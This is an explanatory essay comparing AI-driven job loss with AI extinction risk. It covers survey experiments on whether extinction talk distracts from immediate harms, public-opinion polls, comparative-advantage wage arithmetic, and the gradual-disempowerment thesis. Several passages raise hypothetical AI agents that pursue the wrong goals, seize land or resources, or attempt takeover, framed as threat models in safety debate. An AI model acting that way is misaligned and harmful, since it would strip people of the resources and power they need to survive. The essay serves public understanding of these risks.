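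The example also counts only deaths. Most people who lose their jobs don't die of it, so anyone comparing the two dangers has to decide how many ruined careers are as bad as one death. They also have to decide whether extinction is worse than 8 billion deaths because it rules out all future generations. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore still rank the dangers differently.

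### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Premise 4, the distraction argument, is easier to test. In TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* (September 2026), Lance Ulanoff wrote that the idea of AI ending humanity had "monopolized public discourse", so people might be ignoring more immediate concerns such as jobs. However, the headline says that jobs are what people are really worried about. If that is true, talk of extinction hasn't stopped people from worrying about jobs, though it could still have displaced news coverage of them.

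The best evidence about what people think comes from two political scientists in Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

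They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI as a threat to humanity, one on its immediate harms, and one on its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

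The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right about individuals, the same headlines should also have lowered their ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
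|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance. Only one result fits the distraction argument, a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second study. Its p-value was just above 0.05, and the effect disappeared in the larger third study.

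Hoes and Gilardi name job losses among the harms that worried people most, along with bias and misinformation. But their main results treat immediate harms as a group, so they don't show how the headlines affected worry about jobs in particular. People could also rate every danger highly, because they didn't have to choose between them. And reading five headlines once is a weaker exposure than months of news coverage.

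The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes often about AI risk, called the result "rather definitive" in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025). He also thought that the extinction headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms. The data don't support that, since only one of the increases survives the adjustment. A commenter on his post noticed that the experiments tested whether extinction distracts from present harms, but the authors do not report the reverse.

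Mowshowitz also quoted Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, who said he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. Narayanan thought the argument had failed both for the opinions of individuals and for the work of the advocacy groups that influence policy, because campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics had benefited from each other's efforts despite being unwilling to work together.

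### Money, law and newspaper space

The experiments measured individual concern, so they can't show whether a foundation cut a grant for labour-market research or a legislature spent its time on rogue AI instead of unemployment insurance. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

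In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at these institutional claims. They are mostly philosophers, though Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. They reconstructed the distraction argument from articles by its supporters. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it brings more hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies direct public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

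They found little support for most of it. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but they thought the success of ChatGPT explained both the money and the fear. The same objection applies to Gary Marcus's claim that each new warning brings in more investment. Executives already dominated policy discussions in other industries, where they usually played risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered job displacement, although President Trump has since revoked it.

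Swoboda and colleagues also relied on a 2023 check of several signs of attention. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown since extinction entered the news that spring, and foundations were still funding organisations that work on those harms. This evidence is reassuring but weak, because interest in AI in general was growing after ChatGPT. Searches about present harms could have risen and still have been lower than they would have been without the news coverage of extinction.

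The philosophers concluded that the distraction argument was "largely unsupported", but they allowed that there could be some trade-offs. For instance, a developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning up training data, which someone worried about superintelligence might think useless. That seems right, since budgets are limited even if people can worry about both problems. Whether worry about extinction takes money from work on jobs depends on what the money would otherwise have paid for.

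Campaigners who mainly fear extinction might mobilise more people by talking about jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

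### What the public puts first

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June, in which 71% said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% said it would lead to more. Among people under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

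Americans are more likely to expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs than to worry about their own. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens in the spring, and 64% said advances in AI would decrease the total number of jobs available in the United States. Only 36% of those in work were very or somewhat concerned about AI costing them their job, hours or pay. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey reported by Konduparty (2026), 53% were worried that they or someone else in their household would lose work.

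Answers about extinction depend even more on the wording. In late September, shortly after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A few months earlier, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The September warnings may explain part of the difference, but people can also be concerned about a threat without thinking it likely.

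Quinnipiac's 73% and Pew's 71% also don't show that the public ranks extinction just ahead of jobs, because one is a level of concern and the other is a prediction. A YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, which Anthropic commissioned in late 2025, comes closer to a ranking. Job loss dominated respondents' fears, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

Even then, the top concern depends on which options a survey offers. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, described a study of 16 concerns in which misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were the top three, ahead of the elimination of jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll that offered a choice between two kinds of harm to humanity, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to cause harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

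Worry about extinction has grown alongside worry about jobs, at least on the left. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of Americans expecting fewer jobs also rose over much of that period, which suggests that fear of extinction isn't crowding out fear for jobs. However, Pew's latest survey came before the September warnings.

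Neither worry makes AI a political priority for most people. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all those polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI. The 6% figure may understate concern about jobs, because someone afraid of losing work to AI can name the economy instead.

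## Are job loss and extinction separate problems?

Premise 3 of the jobs argument, that job loss and extinction are separate problems, is also part of the usual safety reply. Several people who worry about extinction reject this premise, though not all for the same reasons.

### Which kind of AI would come first?

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that he doubted unemployment would come first, because of how capable AI would have to be to cause lasting unemployment.

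If AI made truck drivers unnecessary, more than 3 million Americans would need other work. Karnofsky expected them to find it, as displaced workers have through centuries of automation. They would stay unemployed permanently only if AI outperformed them at essentially every job they could move into. He listed some jobs that look hard to automate, such as caring for people who want human company, intricate handwork, interviewing neighbours for surveys, and working on small, picturesque farms that some customers prefer to buy from. These jobs might even pay well, because automation elsewhere would leave people with more money to spend on them.

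AI that made low-skilled workers unemployable would therefore have to do everything that, say, 10% of people can do, including conversation and fine motor control. Karnofsky found it odd to expect such AI decades before AI that can do everything scientists and engineers do. The scientific kind could cause an explosion in productivity and perhaps human extinction, and he thought it might well arrive first, since research may not require social skills or a robot with steady hands. Events so far fit that order. By late 2026 AI could choose AI research experiments more efficiently than human experts, but it had no detectable effect on total employment.

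Karnofsky's argument is effective against predictions that most people will have no work at all, but much weaker against predictions of smaller losses, because he set aside temporary displacement as normal job turnover. He would also count a truck driver who ends up in a care job at half the pay as employed, even though the new job isn't comparable. AI that is good at only a few occupations could cause such losses long before any AI could threaten humanity.

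### One cause for both

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that job loss and extinction from AI usually have the same cause, which is a stronger claim than that they can happen together. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) reduces the case for extinction to three steps: people build AI that does everything better than they do, turn it into agents that pursue goals independently, and fail to give those agents the right goals.

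People normally get what they want by earning wages, investing, making alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. Grace expects more capable agents with different goals to beat them at all of these. She treats a superintelligence that deliberately kills everyone as an extreme and unprecedented case. Even if that never happens, she expects people to lose their money and influence in the ordinary ways, with lost wages only the most visible part. To her, asking whether someone worries more about unemployment or extinction is like asking whether drivers wear seatbelts to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

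Grace allows two exceptions. There could be unemployment without extinction if people built AI that cared about them in the right way. There could also be extinction without unemployment if an extremely capable system killed everyone while they still had jobs. She concedes that if people lost only their wages, the result would be an "excruciating upheaval" but probably not extinction.

The exception for AI that cares about people is broad. Mass unemployment requires only AI that does everything better and more cheaply than people, while extinction, on Grace's account, also requires the AI to act on the wrong goals. If the labs manage to build capable AI that does what its owners tell it, people could lose their jobs without facing a rival agent that wants the rest of what they have.

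LessWrong readers argued about this in the replies to *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*. One commenter imagined a single person controlling all the AI that did all the jobs. That person's family would still have food, so total unemployment would not literally kill everyone. Another replied that nobody was likely to keep even that much control over sufficiently capable AI. The two disagree about whether alignment is hard, which safety researchers were debating long before job loss came up. A third commenter suggested other ways to get unemployment without extinction, such as a failed AI takeover attempt or a public outcry that leads governments to ban further development.

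Grace also finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still be good at political strategy and persuasion. That seems right about skill, but ordinary people get much of their power from rights. Retired people earn no wages, and many would struggle to find a job, yet they own houses and pensions and they vote. Grace replies that people keep such power only if whoever is strongest chooses to grant it.

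### Work that doesn't pay enough to live on

The 2024 LessWrong post that sides with the jobs argument went further than Grace and held that the loss of people's economic value itself causes existential risk. Its author argued that society looks after working people because they produce something. If people stayed competitive at most tasks, AI systems would have reason to trade with them, or at worst enslave them, rather than kill them or let them starve.

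Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that people could be worse than AI at everything and still have work. He was relying on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an hour of AI costs $1 and produces either 100 reports or 50 meals, while a person can produce either 1 report or 2 meals in an hour.

| | Reports in an hour | Meals in an hour | Reports given up to make one meal |
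|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

If AI capacity is scarce, an hour the AI spends cooking is an hour it can't spend on reports. Both sides then gain by trading one report for one meal. The AI's owner gives up one report for a meal, instead of the two reports the AI could have written in the time it takes to cook one, and the person gives up one meal for a report instead of two. Both would be better off at any rate between half a report and two reports per meal.

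If anyone can buy as much AI as they like at $1 an hour, the person does much worse. A meal now costs 2 cents to make ($1 divided by 50) and a report costs 1 cent, and no customer will pay a person more than that. The person can still find work, but it pays only 4 cents an hour for cooking or 1 cent for writing.

By the same calculation, the person can earn at most a twenty-fifth of the price of an hour of AI, because AI is 25 times as fast at cooking, the task where the person is least behind. If scarcity pushed the price of AI up to $1,000 an hour, the most the person could earn would be $40 an hour. People who agree about comparative advantage can therefore still disagree widely about wages, because they expect AI to be more or less scarce.

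*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) contains a formal model of this kind. In a competitive economy, employers pay for work that AI can replace at the human wage or the price of AI, whichever is lower. For workers whom AI can't replace, cheaper AI raises wages on average, because the cost of making a product has to equal its price. A person's prospects therefore depend heavily on which group they are in.

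Whether 4 cents an hour is below subsistence depends on what it buys. An hour's pay still buys two meals, because meals have become cheap (the example ignores the cost of ingredients). The problem is paying for things that AI doesn't make cheaper, such as land, which the person has to bid for against people who own AI. A room at $10 a night would take 250 hours of work. AISafety.info argues more generally that if AI can replace all human labour and costs less to run than a person needs to live on, people with no other income might starve, although some owners might still prefer human workers, for instance to show off.

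*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that human labor will keep its value because people, unlike the horses that engines completely replaced, can use and own the new machines. They will also spend some of the gains on things that other people make. A reply to it points out that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough pay to live on. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* also argues that full employment does not mean workers are doing well.

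Once wages fall below subsistence, people need property or transfers, and either way somebody has to enforce their rights. Habryka thought that people with land could live off it, but he worried that AI systems would take the land, which he considered no more an unemployment problem than a war would be. His reasons for worrying were that a party with an overwhelming advantage finds taking easier than buying, and that keeping the Earth habitable would get in the way of many large projects.

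Another commenter answered that if people had enough control over AI to make it respect property, they could probably also make it obey laws against killing and laws that support the poor. The original post's author added that the police would need their own AI to keep up with AI criminals, so enforcing property rights would depend on alignment too.

Habryka is right that unemployment alone doesn't kill people who own enough and can keep it. But his reply doesn't refute the post's point that valuable work gives others a selfish reason to keep the worker alive and reasonably content. Someone who lives on property or benefits has to rely on the law instead.

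### States and companies that no longer need people

*Gradual disempowerment* means humans lose influence step by step as AI takes over the work, spending and decisions that institutions now need people for. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) as an alternative to stories of sudden takeover. They argue that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people to function.

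Companies need workers, so they must offer acceptable pay and conditions, and workers can strike or refuse to do something harmful. Companies also need customers, most of whom earn their money by working. If AI does the work, and most spending comes from its owners or other AI-run businesses, companies lose both reasons to cater to ordinary people. In the extreme case, Kulveit and colleagues fear an economy so specialised in serving AI that it no longer maintains the supply chains people need to survive.

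Governments now collect much of their revenue from people's work, which gives them a reason to keep citizens healthy and educated. They would have less reason to do so if most of the money came from AI companies. Governments also need soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can delay carrying out orders or talk to a journalist. If AI that obeyed orders replaced these people, governments would no longer face this resistance.

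Nobody has to plan this. A ministry that replaces its clerks with AI saves money, and a country that keeps slower human commanders may fear losing a war to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks even if they grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. Redistribution might prevent poverty, but it would also make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

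*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* proposes that industrialisation gave ordinary people unusual leverage, because it gathered them in cities where they could strike, and because states came to rely on their taxes and their willingness to fight. It acknowledges that there is no single accepted theory of what caused democracy, so nobody can confidently say what would happen to democracy if that leverage disappeared.

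*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, argues that governments living on oil money neglect their people and that governments living on AI money would do the same. It also claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little political power, so they are a better example of dependence than of poverty. Norway also complicates the argument, because it was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may survive a change in where a government's money comes from if they exist before the change.

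At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as having called superhuman intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs." People mocked the remark on Twitter. Jess Whittlestone, who works on AI policy, thought the mockery reasonable, but in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* she explains that she came to suspect job loss and extinction were more closely related than they sound. If AI replaced nearly all human work, people might have very little control over the resources they need to survive.

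She says this assumes that AI becomes better than people at most cognitive tasks, that it takes over a large majority of valuable work, and that people fail to keep high-level control of the AI systems in the economy. She considers all three assumptions debatable but reasonable. The one about control matters most, because without it her scenario is one of mass unemployment under governments that can still respond.

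### Why disempowerment might not follow

Critics of the theory think that people could keep control through ownership, taxes and votes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give it to people. The essay argues that power would instead end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. They would probably keep control if their AI were aligned, because they could ask it for truthful warnings and would be few enough to coordinate. The author guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

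This is a good objection to the claim that *all* humans would lose power, but it offers little comfort to anyone outside the small group. Voters can redistribute the money only if their votes still count. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought whose views Qureshi describes, thinks that law, elections and public pressure could continue formally but lose their force, because an elite with powerful AI would no longer need other people to carry out even its largest projects. The essay's other reply is that a gradual process gives people time to notice and respond, which is true, but they would have to respond while they still had leverage.

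Job loss has a fairly direct route to existential risk, but only a long and uncertain one to extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as a separate outcome from extinction, in which people might be numerous and prosperous but have no realistic way of regaining their influence. That outcome is still an existential risk by definition. Poverty doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment. Neither does dependence alone, since people routinely hand decisions to others while keeping the power to change the rules.

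*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. The criticism is fair, though it applies equally to predictions of mass unemployment.

### Which policies would help with both?

Slowing AI down could help with both problems, because workers would have more time to change jobs and researchers would have more time to find faults. But a narrow limit might help with only one of them. If governments limited only the use of AI in workplaces, a lab could still build a dangerous system on its own premises. Companies could go on replacing staff with existing models if governments limited only the training of more powerful ones.

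Some measures would protect both jobs and the influence that comes with them. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* recommends strengthening unions, steering AI development towards tools that help people work, and changing taxes that make it cheaper to buy AI than to hire someone. A tax on AI use could also pay for support. A proposal for such a tax urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. These measures would slow gradual disempowerment but would do almost nothing to stop a superintelligence from seizing control.

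A basic income deals with poverty, but Whittlestone points out that giving people money to live on is different from giving them power in a society where they don't have jobs. Shares in AI companies, owned outright, might do somewhat better, because a government would find it harder to take property than to cut a payment, at least while courts still enforced property rights. Retraining and wage insurance help displaced workers but do little to change who controls AI.

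Whittlestone also suggests asking which jobs people should keep so that humanity retains power, including some in politics and infrastructure. Reserving jobs for human soldiers, judges and senior officials might preserve an important check on governments, but it wouldn't help most paralegals or call centre workers.

Research on aligning and containing AI systems addresses loss of control but doesn't help people who lose their jobs to AI. It might even speed up job loss, since companies will hand more of their work to AI they can trust.
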